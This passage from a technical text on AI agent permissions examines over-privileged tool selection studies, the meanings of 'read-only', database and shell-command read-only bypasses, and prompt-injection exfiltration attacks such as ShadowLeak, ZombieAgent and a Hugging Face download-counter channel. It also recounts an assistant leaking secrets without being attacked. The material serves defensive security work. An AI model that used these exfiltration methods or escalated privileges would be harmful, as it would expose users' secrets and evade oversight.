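*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) presents 544 scenarios across eight areas, including databases, healthcare and infrastructure. In each, an agent has a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete the task. Three of the tools have modest permissions, and three have more than the task needs. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. The modest tools make the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications. One of the powerful tools writes directly to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to update every company directory at once.

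The modest tools return a temporary error the first time the agent calls them, such as a message that the service is down for maintenance. Yang and colleagues then count how often the agent uses a powerful tool within five turns before trying all the modest ones. The rate exceeded 30 per cent for six of the eleven models and was highest for Qwen3-8B, at 64.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent.

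GPT-5.2 chose powerful tools much more often after errors. It chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Across most of the models, the most common excesses were using administrator-level access and bypassing checks, and the least common was affecting more people or systems than the task required.

General safety training did not stop agents from choosing more privilege than they needed. Yang and colleagues applied an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a separate test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Training aimed at over-privileged choices worked better, though Qwen3-8B still made them in 27 per cent of scenarios.

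The models may not know which tools are powerful. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running the same 544 scenarios on eight models. In one condition, each tool's description ended with a label giving its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. The tool that writes straight to the employee database, for example, was labeled "administer" with a cost of 8. Other conditions gave only an instruction to use the least privilege necessary, gave both the instruction and the labels, or replaced the labels with irrelevant response times.

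The labels reduced how often agents used a powerful tool before trying every modest one. The irrelevant response times did not, so the models were responding to the labels' content. But much of the improvement was only delay. With labels, several models tried all three modest tools, got an error from each, and then called a powerful one, even though a second call to any modest tool would have succeeded.

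The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each of the five larger models used a powerful tool.

| Model | Premature, no help | Premature, labels | At any point, no help | At any point, labels | At any point, labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 77.2 | 73.0 | 39.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 87.3 | 76.5 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 62.9 | 71.3 | 51.3 |
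| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 16.0 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 |

Yang and colleagues' measure covers only premature use of powerful tools, so it makes some models look far more restrained than they were. Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool prematurely in 18 per cent of scenarios and at some point in 87 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 really was restrained, but it completed only 19.9 per cent of the tasks. It usually tried each modest tool once, then stopped and reported the failure.

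The scenarios are harsher than ordinary work because every less powerful tool fails at first. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 70.4 per cent of scenarios with these failures and 8.1 per cent without them. Newer models may also behave better. But errors are common wherever permissions are narrow, because a sandbox produces one each time it blocks something. Claude Code's retry outside the sandbox puts the model in much the same position as in these experiments, with a failed command and a more powerful way to run it.

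Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are easy to add to enforcement but can't replace it. Even with the best combination, Qwen3.5-397B used excessive power in almost two out of five scenarios. Removing the master-credential tool would have prevented every model in the study from using it.

### Small writes with large effects

Write access to a single file can still be broad, depending on how the file is used afterwards. Suppose the billing agent's folder is inside the billing project, and the nightly job runs every script it finds in the project. A test script the agent left in its folder would run that night with the billing job's permissions, which include issuing invoices. The agent's sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because the agent wrote only where it was allowed to and the billing job runs outside the sandbox.

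Other people and programs may later run what an agent wrote, outside the limits that applied to the agent. OpenAI therefore advises treating some files and folders as sensitive, including build steps, shared folders and the startup files that run when somebody opens a terminal.

Some files hold the agent's own permissions, and an agent that can edit them can give itself wider access the next time it starts. Other files list hooks, which are commands that a program runs automatically at set moments. Claude Code runs hooks outside the sandbox with the user's full access, so an agent that can add a hook can do anything the user can do.

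Protected paths are exceptions inside a writable folder. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands change the working folder but blocks changes to hooks, terminal startup files, its own settings and the configuration folders of common code editors. Giving the agent write access to the surrounding folder, or to the protected file by name, doesn't lift the block. The only way to lift it is to turn off file protection altogether. On Linux, the sandbox also stops commands from creating settings files that don't exist yet. It puts an empty read-only file where each would go and removes it afterwards.

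Codex protects fewer places than Claude Code but restricts writes to them more fully. In its default mode, Codex makes the entire folder that stores a project's version history read-only, along with two folders of agent configuration. Within the history folder, Claude Code blocks writes only to the hooks and configuration, so the agent can still save commits. A sandboxed Codex command needs approval to do that.

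A list of protected paths works for files whose purpose is known in advance. But every project has its own build scripts and scheduled jobs, which a coding agent often has to edit to do its work, so no general list can protect them all. Exceptions to the sandbox create further gaps. Docker, a program for running software in containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so users commonly exempt it. It then runs outside the sandbox, but it can take its instructions from a configuration file in the working folder, which the agent can edit. Anthropic recommends exempting as few commands as possible, and users can also require their approval for each exempted command.

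Staged changes have the same weakness when the permitted operation starts another workflow or agent. GitHub's safe outputs include starting another workflow, assigning an issue to a coding agent and opening a new agent session. The default limits are three workflows, one assignment and one session per run. These limits are a poor measure of the possible effect, because a workflow that publishes software needs to start only once to reach every user. Anyone who enables such an operation should judge it by what the other workflow or agent can do.

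For the billing agent, the simplest precaution is to put its folder outside every project and make sure no scheduled job runs files from it. Its test scripts then run only when the agent runs them, inside the sandbox. If a script is worth keeping, an engineer can read it and move it into the project.

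## Operations that look like reading but change something

When the billing agent opens a support ticket, the ticketing system may mark it as read. The customer's message doesn't change, but support staff may now assume that a colleague is dealing with it. Whether opening the ticket counts as "read-only" depends on the definition, and people use the term in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of "read-only"

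Each meaning in this table keeps the requirements of those above it and adds one. The last column gives an operation that meets the earlier requirements but fails the new one.

| Meaning | What it adds | An operation that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only in intent | The caller asks for no change | Asking the system to delete a ticket |
| Target unchanged | The data in the target stay the same | Opening a ticket that the system then marks as read |
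| No side effects | No other system changes either | Running a query that adds to the company's bill |
| Unobservable | No outsider can tell that the read took place | Contacting a website over a connection that somebody is monitoring |

An operation has to meet all the requirements because it can meet one without meeting another. For example, if a server refuses a request to delete a ticket, the data stay the same even though the caller asked for a change. A private log entry is a change, but no outsider can see it.

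A side effect is any change an operation makes to any system, besides returning its result. By that definition, almost everything a computer does has side effects. Opening a file may update its last-access time, and most servers log every request. Few of these changes harm anyone. A log entry usually doesn't matter if the worry is that an agent will break things, but it can expose secrets if an outsider can read the log.

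The case for broad read access assumes that reading changes nothing. To rule out accidental damage, a read must leave its target unchanged and have no harmful side effects elsewhere. Protecting secrets requires more, because an outsider may be able to observe a read that does no damage. But "read-only" often guarantees only that the caller intended no change.

### What the web calls safe

Browsers and web servers communicate through a protocol called HTTP. Each request names a method, such as GET to retrieve something, POST to submit something or DELETE to remove something. The HTTP standard defines GET and a few other methods as "safe".

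A safe HTTP method is read-only in intent, but the server may still change something when it handles the request. In a passage quoted by thoughtbot, a software consultancy, RFC 7231 defines a method as safe if it is "essentially read-only", meaning that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. Reasonable use also shouldn't cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden. The server may still do other things when it receives a safe request, but the client isn't accountable for them. RFC 9110 has since replaced RFC 7231 (RFC Editor, 2022). MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* also allows servers to log requests and keep statistics, and http.dev's *HTTP Methods* says that incrementing a counter as a side effect doesn't change a method's classification.

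In May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked them. This was reasonable if following a link changes nothing, but some links in Backpack, a new organiser from the software company 37signals, deleted things. Within two days of the release, customers reported that their Backpack pages were disappearing. Web Accelerator was following the links that deleted things, as the company explained in Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), and bypassing the pop-up that would have asked the user to confirm.

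Hicks (2005) reports in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* that a few customers lost whole accounts, and that 37signals blocked Google's accelerator within 30 minutes of finding the cause. Google had tried to avoid links that perform an action by ignoring addresses that contained a question mark, because it assumed such links usually have one. Marissa Mayer, Google's director of consumer web, admitted that this assumption might be wrong, and Jason Fried, 37signals' president, admitted that a deletion should technically use a button instead of a link.

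The standard at the time allowed both positions. It specified that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve, but Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that a companion standard defines those words to allow exceptions for valid reasons. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals argued that many developers had considered a login a sufficient reason, since automatic programs couldn't get past one. Web Accelerator could get past logins because it worked through the user's own browser.

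An agent that browses with its user's login could restrict itself to GET requests and still delete a customer's record if a developer put the deletion behind a link. The harness can't detect this from the request method, because a harmless page and a badly designed deletion both use GET.

### Reads that use something up

Some systems change data when they read it. Programs often pass work to each other through queues, and taking a message from a queue usually hides it from other readers or removes it. If the billing agent inspected a queue of unsent invoices this way, the program that sends them might never receive the ones the agent looked at. Some queue systems have a separate operation for looking at a message without taking it, and an agent with read access should have only that operation.

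A link to reset a password or accept an invitation often expires once someone opens it, so an agent that opens every link in a mailbox to see where it leads may leave the owner with links that no longer work. Hicks reports a related case from 2005, in which a programmer couldn't stay signed in to his email. He thought Web Accelerator was fetching the sign-out link as soon as he arrived.

Reading a record can also lock it. A commenter on the 37signals post described systems he had built in which requesting a record for editing locked it for everyone else. A program that fetched every record in advance would have locked them all without changing any.

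Reads can cost money or slow a system down even when they change no data. Many cloud databases charge by the amount of data a query scans, so an agent that keeps searching a company's full order history can run up a large bill. A commenter on Web Accelerator asked whether site owners could handle twenty times their usual traffic overnight, even if every page it fetched was harmless. Under draft guidance from the IETF, an internet standards body, crawlers (programs that read websites in bulk) should limit their speed to avoid overloading servers. Checking requests one at a time won't prevent these problems, because each request may add little to the bill or the load even when the total is large.

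### Database queries that do more than read

In SQL, the language that most databases use, a query that retrieves data begins with the word SELECT. But a SELECT query can call functions, some of which have side effects. Node.js Security describes a function that ends another user's connection to the database.

The first word of a query is weak evidence that the query only reads data, yet some tools that connect agents to databases have relied on it. According to OSV, a public database of software flaws, one tool's read-only mode checked only that a request began with SELECT, even though the request could contain several statements. Akamai found a similar check in a tool for Apache Pinot, a database for large-scale analysis.

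A more careful design can also fail. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examines a server that Anthropic published as a reference example for connecting agents to PostgreSQL databases. Before running each query, the server opened a read-only transaction, during which PostgreSQL refuses any statement that would change data. But the server accepted several statements in one request, so a request could end the transaction and then run statements without the restriction, including ones that delete every table.

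The fix was to accept only one statement per request and discard the database connection after each request. Datadog also recommends a database role with few permissions, which would block unauthorised changes even outside the transaction. A restricted role alone would not have been enough, because different users' requests could share a connection. One user could change that connection's settings, for example by making the query time limit extremely short, and cause other users' queries to fail.

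A researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic in November 2024, eight days after the server's release, and Datadog reported it independently the following April. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and retired the project, but never updated the package that people install. In August 2025, the package still had about 21,000 downloads a week.

Amazon's Postgres server for agents relied on a list of forbidden inputs to enforce its read-only mode. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reports that the list was incomplete, which could let an attacker modify data. The list omitted a function that changes the database's settings when a query calls it, according to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed that a query could also bypass read-only mode and run operating-system commands on the database's machine. This attack required a role with administrator rights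 or permission to start programs. Version 1.1.7 of the server fixes both flaws.

In both notices, AWS describes a minimal database role as the strongest control. Callahan reaches the same conclusion about Postgres MCP Pro in *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security*. The tool's restricted mode combined read-only transactions with a list of permitted statements, but a flaw made it possible to bypass both.

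### Commands whose options run other programs

Approving a shell command by name has a similar weakness, because the command's options can change what it does. A program that sorts lines of text normally displays the result, but one option makes it write the result to a file. Other options make it run a second program, perhaps to compress temporary files. If the harness approves the sorting program as read-only without checking its options, it also approves whatever the second program does.

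Claude Code used to approve several commands by default because they normally only read. It tried to block their dangerous options by searching each command's text for forbidden patterns. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) describes eight ways around this check, each of which could let an attacker run a command of their choice without the user's approval.

- The patterns omitted some options that start other programs or write files.
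- One program accepts shortened option names, so a pattern that blocked the full name missed the abbreviation.
- One of the approved programs can run other commands from within its own editing language, without any special option.
- Claude Code and the program it was checking sometimes interpreted the same text differently. Claude Code treated a word as an option's value, while the program treated it as the next command to run.
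- The shell replaces certain parts of a command before running it, so the command that ran could differ from the text that Claude Code had checked.

To exploit any of these flaws, an attacker would have needed to get instructions into something the agent read. Anthropic fixed them in version 1.0.93 by replacing a list of forbidden options with a list of permitted ones, which blocks any option nobody has considered instead of letting it through. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaws 8.7 out of 10 for severity on the current version of the standard scale and 9.8 on the previous one.

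### Labels written by the tool's supplier

When a tool comes from another supplier, the harness may have little information about it beyond the supplier's description. Many agents use such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software. An MCP server gives the agent a set of tools and can label any of them as read-only. The harness may then run the labeled tools without asking the user to confirm.

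The Model Context Protocol (2026) project says these labels are only hints. A server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, so the specification requires harnesses to distrust labels unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a harness could use a label it couldn't trust. In practice, most harnesses treat any server the user has installed as trusted.

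Even an accurate label covers only part of the problem. The read-only label indicates whether a tool modifies its environment, and a separate label indicates whether it interacts with outside systems. A tool that fetches web pages could be correctly labeled read-only and still make requests that a site's owner can see. Labels also apply to a tool as a whole, even when the potential for harm depends on the input, as with a tool that accepts any SQL query. The project's working group is considering whether harnesses should evaluate some labels each time a tool is called.

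Under the specification, the default assumption is that an unlabeled tool can make destructive changes and interact with outside systems. This is sensible, though harnesses vary in how strictly they apply it. Where a guarantee is needed, the project recommends controls such as sandboxes and network restrictions.

### A download counter that could carry secrets

In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed a flaw in Claude Code (CVE-2026-54316) that could leak secrets through requests that appeared only to read data.

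Claude Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages asks for permission before it contacts most sites. Anthropic had pre-approved about 98 sites so that the agent could consult documentation without interrupting the user. Arent's *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on a conference talk by the flaw's discoverer, gives that number. One of the sites was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. The approval covered every page on the site, including an attacker's files.

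Hugging Face displays how many times people have downloaded each model, and it counts requests for certain files as downloads. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record of the flaw, describes how an attacker could use these counts to learn a secret the agent can access, such as a token. The attacker would plant instructions in something the agent was going to read, directing it to fetch particular files from the attacker's collection. The secret would determine which files the agent fetched, so the attacker could work it out from which counts had gone up.

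The agent would never have sent the secret to the attacker directly. Each request was read-only in intent and left the requested file unchanged, but it also raised the download count, which anyone could see.

The flaw affected every version from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163, which fixed it. According to the advisory reproduced by GitLab, users with automatic updates had already received the fix. MITRE's record attributes the flaw to approval of the site name alone, which let any page on the site through without a prompt, regardless of the user's own tool restrictions, but it doesn't describe how the fix works. For people who couldn't update immediately, Wiz recommended keeping sensitive files and credentials away from Claude Code in automated jobs, and not letting it process text from strangers where credentials were present.

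MITRE's record rates the vulnerability's severity at 6.0 out of 10 (medium), while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) also lists 9.1 (critical) on the older version of the scale. The 6.0 rating reflects that the attack needs particular conditions and some unwitting involvement by a user. The record listed no known exploitation when it appeared on 23 June 2026.

The 6.0 rating is also based on a serious loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, meaning no improper change to data. Yet the same record classifies the flaw as a covert storage channel, which passes information through something a system stores. The two entries are compatible because an extra download does not damage Hugging Face. But a harness that checked only whether a request could damage anything would have approved every request in this attack.

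### How Novee found it

Elad Meged of Novee Security, which uses AI agents to test other organisations' defences, made the discovery. He targeted the default setup for running Claude Code automatically on GitHub and demonstrated his attacks on Anthropic's repository. Arent's notes describe three rounds over about three months.

1. The setup approved certain Git commands in advance. One of them had an option that could start another program, and none of the 23 checks on the command's text caught it. Anthropic's fix removed most shell commands from the setup.
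2. Claude Code still automatically approved more than 40 commands as read-only. A separate list confined some of them to the project's folder, but that list was shorter, so the remaining commands could read files anywhere on the machine. Anthropic initially replied that it had never intended this restriction as a security barrier. Meged then showed that a reporting feature could publish secrets obtained this way, and Anthropic closed that route.
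3. The agent could still read the secrets but had no obvious way to release them. Meged found the download counter.

In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged says the last method needs no connection to an attacker, no writes and no logs. That is true of the agent's own actions, but Hugging Face's server wrote data when it updated the count.

Meged explains that a harness decides early that an operation is safe, and later steps rely on that decision after the circumstances have changed. A command that only reads a file may be harmless until another step publishes its output. He recommends checking again when a later step uses the result. He also criticises paying researchers for each bug, because it encourages a company to consider the matter closed when the underlying weakness remains.

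His findings at two other companies fit this explanation. Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, checked its list of permitted commands when loading the list but did not enforce it when running commands. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Google gave the flaw the maximum severity of 10.0 and changed how the program decides what to trust when it runs unattended. In one of OpenAI's workflows, an agent that processed strangers' text could write a file that a second agent, with more access, loaded as its instructions. OpenAI separated the two stages.

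Novee has a commercial interest in such findings, but all three companies made changes in response. The demonstrations show that the attacks were possible in default setups, but not how many other organisations were exposed or whether anyone else had used the same methods.

### A test for classifying an operation

Someone setting permissions needs to classify an operation by its exact call, including its options and the account it uses. There are four questions to ask about the call, one for each meaning of "read-only". If the answer to a question is unknown, assuming yes is safer.

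1. Could the call request a change or start another program, given any input the agent can supply? If so, it needs write permission.
2. Will the target be different for the next person or program that uses it? If so, it also needs write permission, even if the agent only wanted to look.
3. Could it change or burden anything else, such as a bill, a lock or a busy server? If so, it needs a limit on quantity, or a copy of the data that nobody else depends on.
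4. Could an outsider detect the call? If so, it can carry information out, and whether to allow it depends on what secrets the agent can read.

The table applies the test to three things the billing agent might do.

| Question | Read the import script in a local copy of the code | Average last month's invoices in the live database | Open a link in a customer's ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a change? | No, if the tool only displays files | Possibly, if the agent writes its own SQL | Unknown, because a stranger chose the link |
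| Alters the target? | No | No, if the role can only read | Possibly, as the link may work only once |
| Affects anything else? | Nothing that matters | Yes, it adds load and perhaps cost | Probably, through the site's logs or counters |
| Visible to outsiders? | No | No, if the company runs the database itself | Yes, to the site's owner at least |
| Suitable rule | Allow | Allow through a read-only role, preferably on a copy | Ask first, or block |

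Most of the billing investigation could pass this test, because the company can give the agent local copies of the logs, code and tickets. Reading such copies changes almost nothing, but this is much less reliably true of reading live systems or the web.

For the database query, the company could rely on a label or enforce the limit in the database itself. A label such as "read-only query" depends on someone anticipating every function and option that might make it false, and a single omission can let a change through. With a read-only role, the database rejects the change and returns an error even if someone missed a case. But the agent must not be able to lift the restriction itself. In the case Datadog examined, Postgres enforced the read-only transaction, but the agent's own request could end it.

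Labels are still useful for deciding when to ask the user. AWS recommends combining its list of forbidden inputs with a minimal role, so the role limits the damage if a query gets past the list. If the company has time to set up only one, the role is the better choice.

A read-only role mainly keeps the target unchanged and does less to prevent side effects. An agent that can read every table may also be able to run a query that ties up the database for an hour. The company running the agent can't enforce anything on someone else's server. Anthropic had no control over what Hugging Face counted, and Hugging Face had no obvious reason to refuse requests for public files. The leak had to be prevented on the agent's side, by keeping the secret out of the agent's reach or blocking the request before it left.

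## How secrets leave through permitted channels

The billing agent can't change a customer's record, but it can copy that record or the database password in the configuration file into its report. Limiting write access keeps the company's records correct but doesn't keep them private, because disclosing a record doesn't change it.

In security, exfiltration means moving information to someone who isn't entitled to it. It requires only an outward channel, which is anything the agent can do that an outsider can observe, whether or not anyone meant it for communication. Public comments and requests to websites are both outward channels.

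### The confinement problem

Confinement was already a recognised problem when Saltzer and Schroeder described it in 1975. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagines a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer can stop the program from opening any other data, but the program might still pass its input to its owner. The confinement problem is how to prevent this. Lampson points out that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong results, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

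Some of his examples are obvious, such as saving the data in a file that the owner opens later, but others are less so. The program could encode data in the bill for its services, since the owner gets a copy. On a system that locks files while they are in use, it could leak data just by opening files to read them, because the owner can repeatedly check whether a particular file is locked and get a yes or a no each time. The program could also alternate between heavy and light computing, so that another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed.

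Lampson sorts these channels into three kinds, and agents have all of them.

| Kind of channel | Lampson's example | A counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Storage that others can inspect | A file whose lock another program can test | A notes folder that other agents read |
| Legitimate output | The bill | A report, a comment or a web search |
| Covert, never intended for information | The load on a shared computer | How long the agent takes to reply |

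Forbidding the program to call any other program would solve the problem, but Lampson thought this impractical. He proposed that a confined program should keep no memory between calls, and that any program it calls should also be confined unless the customer trusts it. The customer should also determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels, for instance by calculating the bill from published prices. If that takes too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit how much information a covert channel can carry.

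According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that the storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones slows the system unreasonably. With agents, the legitimate channel is probably the hardest to close. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could leak only a few bits or tens of bits. An agent's report can't be restricted nearly as much, because the engineer asked for the explanation it contains.

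The billing agent also breaks the rule about memory, since it keeps its notes from one night to the next. If it copies the password into its notes and an agent with web access reads them a week later, that agent can leak the password.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduces the problem to three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

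- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

Willison advises against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally all at once, though it may have any two. It is easy to combine all three by accident. A tool that reads a user's email provides both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can send the user a message. Even offering the user a link to click counts as external communication. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, because he considers that rate a failure in web application security.

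Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three, the agent needs supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The table gives Meta's example of each permitted pair.

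| Pair | Example | How the missing property is controlled |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details | The user confirms every booking, and the assistant doesn't open addresses it has constructed itself |
| A and C | A research assistant that browses freely and fills in forms | The browser has no saved logins, and the assistant gets little private information |
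| B and C | A coding agent that changes a company's live systems | A filter admits only material from trusted authors |

Meta also allows an agent to switch pairs during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal data.

Unlike Willison's trifecta, Meta's rule counts the ability to change state. An agent that reads strangers' text and can delete a private database, but can't contact anyone outside, therefore has all three of Meta's properties but lacks one part of the trifecta.

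The billing agent has property A because strangers write many of the tickets, and property B because the code contains passwords. Giving it broad read access and narrow write access is therefore an attempt to limit it to Meta's first pair. The agent stays within that pair only if the write limits also remove every outward channel, or if a person checks what goes through the remaining ones. Once the agent can open web pages of its choice, it has all three properties, even though it can still write only to one folder and one draft.

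The count must also include everything the agent can call. Willison describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming environment. Tiny text on a web page led the main agent to collect credentials and code, and a second agent that operates a browser sent them to a malicious site. Lampson's rule that a confined program may call only trusted or confined programs would have forbidden this arrangement.

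### How much a narrow channel carries

Both rules treat external communication as either present or absent, but an agent that can send only a yes or a no is less dangerous than one that can send a page of text. How much an agent can send can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

A choice among 64 equally likely symbols takes 6 bits, because 64 is 2⁶. An access key of 40 such symbols therefore holds 240 bits. If an outsider can see which of 64 web addresses an agent opens, each request also carries 6 bits, so 40 requests are enough to reveal the key. If the outsider learns only whether a run succeeded or failed, each run carries one bit, so revealing the key takes 240 runs.

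A 10-megabyte file holds 80 million bits. The table compares the two secrets, assuming that neither can be compressed and that a report contains 10,000 characters drawn from the same 64 symbols.

| What the outsider sees each time | Bits | Times needed for the key | Times needed for the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 1 | 240 | 80 million |
| One of 8 labels on a ticket | 3 | 80 | About 27 million |
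| One of 64 addresses | 6 | 40 | About 13 million |
| One of 4,096 addresses | 12 | 20 | About 7 million |
| A free-text report | 60,000 | 1 | About 1,330 |

At one request per second, requests to the 64 addresses would leak the key in 40 seconds and the file in about five months. A narrow channel therefore protects bulk data far better than it protects short keys. Somebody is also much more likely to notice 13 million requests than 40.

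Cutting the list of addresses from 4,096 to 64 removes more than 98 per cent of them but only doubles the number of requests needed to leak the key. Limiting the number of requests works better, provided the limit applies across runs. With a limit of ten requests that resets each night, an agent could still leak the whole key in four nights.

These figures also depend on having counted every channel. An agent that can choose both an address and the minute at which to open it can send more than 6 bits per request, if the outsider can see the time. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Noise doesn't make a channel safe, because a sender can get the message through by repeating or encoding it, though this takes longer.

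### ShadowLeak

In 2025 the security company Radware tested whether a stranger's email could make ChatGPT give away the contents of an inbox. The test used Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that required no click from the victim.

1. The attacker sends the victim an ordinary-looking email, with instructions hidden by formatting such as white text on a white background.
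2. The inbox also contains a genuine message from the personnel department with an employee's name and home address.
3. The victim asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about a new employee process.
4. The agent reads both messages. Following the hidden instructions, it opens a web address on the attacker's server that has the employee's details encoded in it.

The server's log then contains the details. The agent's only action on the outside world was to open a web page.

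Radware needed several attempts to get the agent to send the data. The agent refused both a plain instruction and one that the email presented as the user's own request. When the email named the browsing tool to use, the agent sometimes tried, but the request often failed. Telling it to retry helped, though it sometimes left out the personal details. The attack became reliable once the email told the agent to encode the details first, supposedly for security. According to Radware, this worked because the model encoded the details before passing the request on, so the software that carried out the request received only a harmless-looking string.

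The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer couldn't have detected it with its own network filters. Radware warned that any data source connected to ChatGPT was exposed in the same way. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so that it could no longer add data to them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that got around this restriction. The attacker's email supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the secret by opening them one at a time. With 37 addresses to choose from, each request carried about 5 bits, where previously a single request could carry a whole record. A series of these requests could still leak a name. To keep the characters in order, Radware made a separate set of addresses for each position. Radware reported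 the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December.

*ZombieAgent* also shows why Lampson wanted confined programs to have no memory. A file that the victim shared with ChatGPT once could plant instructions in its saved memories, and ChatGPT would then leak information from later conversations as well.

### How often such attacks work

Radware reports that the final version of ShadowLeak succeeded in 100 per cent of repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints much of the same email and reports a 50 per cent success rate. Neither company gives the number of trials. Radware had several versions of the email and sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report, which may explain the difference. Radware is also developing a product to protect agents, and OpenAI was assessing its own product. OpenAI has since changed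 that product, so neither figure estimates today's risk.

OpenAI adds that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. This is only partly reassuring, because Radware's first attempts failed for the same reason, and an attacker who can keep sending emails needs only one to work. If each email had an independent 50 per cent chance of working, five emails would give the attacker a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. If a filter stopped 95 per cent of attacks, leaving each email a 5 per cent chance, the attacker would need 45 emails to have a 90 per cent chance of success.

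Success rates also depend on the design of the test. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), the agent receives a made-up secret and a page of hostile text, then takes a single action. A trial counts as a leak if the agent sends the secret to an untrusted site or includes it in its reply. Allowing only one action makes the result unambiguous but excludes retries, which helped ShadowLeak succeed.

### A file-reading tool outside the isolation

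In 2026 Microsoft found a leak in the version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub. Its researchers had noticed prompt injection attempts in public projects that used AI in their automated workflows. Some of the injected instructions were in comments that the model could read but people viewing the page couldn't see.

Anthropic had anticipated part of the risk. When strangers could trigger a workflow, Claude Code ran shell commands in a sandbox and removed secrets from the settings those commands inherited. But the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the main program, as it does elsewhere in Claude Code. Linux makes a running program's settings available as if they were a file, so the tool could read the main program's settings, including the key that the workflow used to pay for Anthropic's model.

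Microsoft tested this in its laboratory with the protection for shell commands switched on. It planted a request that presented the task as a compliance review and instructed the model to alter the key slightly before writing it out. This got past both the model's usual refusal to reveal credentials and GitHub's secret scanner, which looks for keys in their standard format. Depending on the workflow, an attacker could then have collected the key through a web request, a comment or a public log. Workflow settings in public projects are public, so the attacker could have checked in advance which of these routes was available.

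Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. Anthropic fixed it on 5 May, in version 2.1.128, by making the tool refuse some sensitive system files. That protects those files but leaves the tool outside the sandbox.

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports a leak through an even more ordinary channel, the public summary that Claude Code's GitHub workflow used to publish after each task. An outsider could open an issue that tricked the agent into putting an access token in that summary. Anthropic's documentation had described letting strangers trigger the workflow as risky and suitable only with extremely limited permissions, but Anthropic's own example workflow allowed it. Anthropic switched the summary off by default after RyotaK's report. In February 2026, attackers exploited a similar mistake in the workflows of Cline, another coding agent.

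### Disclosure without an attacker

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case from NordLayer, a network security company, that involved no attacker. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for the access token it needed. The same file contained production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

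The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks. Each time, the file's contents went to the outside company that ran the model. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant read all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It eventually said that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

Neither avoiding the lethal trifecta nor following the Rule of Two would have prevented this. The assistant could read private data and communicate externally, and it made the mistake without hostile text prompting it. Meta acknowledges that its Rule of Two doesn't cover agents' own errors or excessive privileges.

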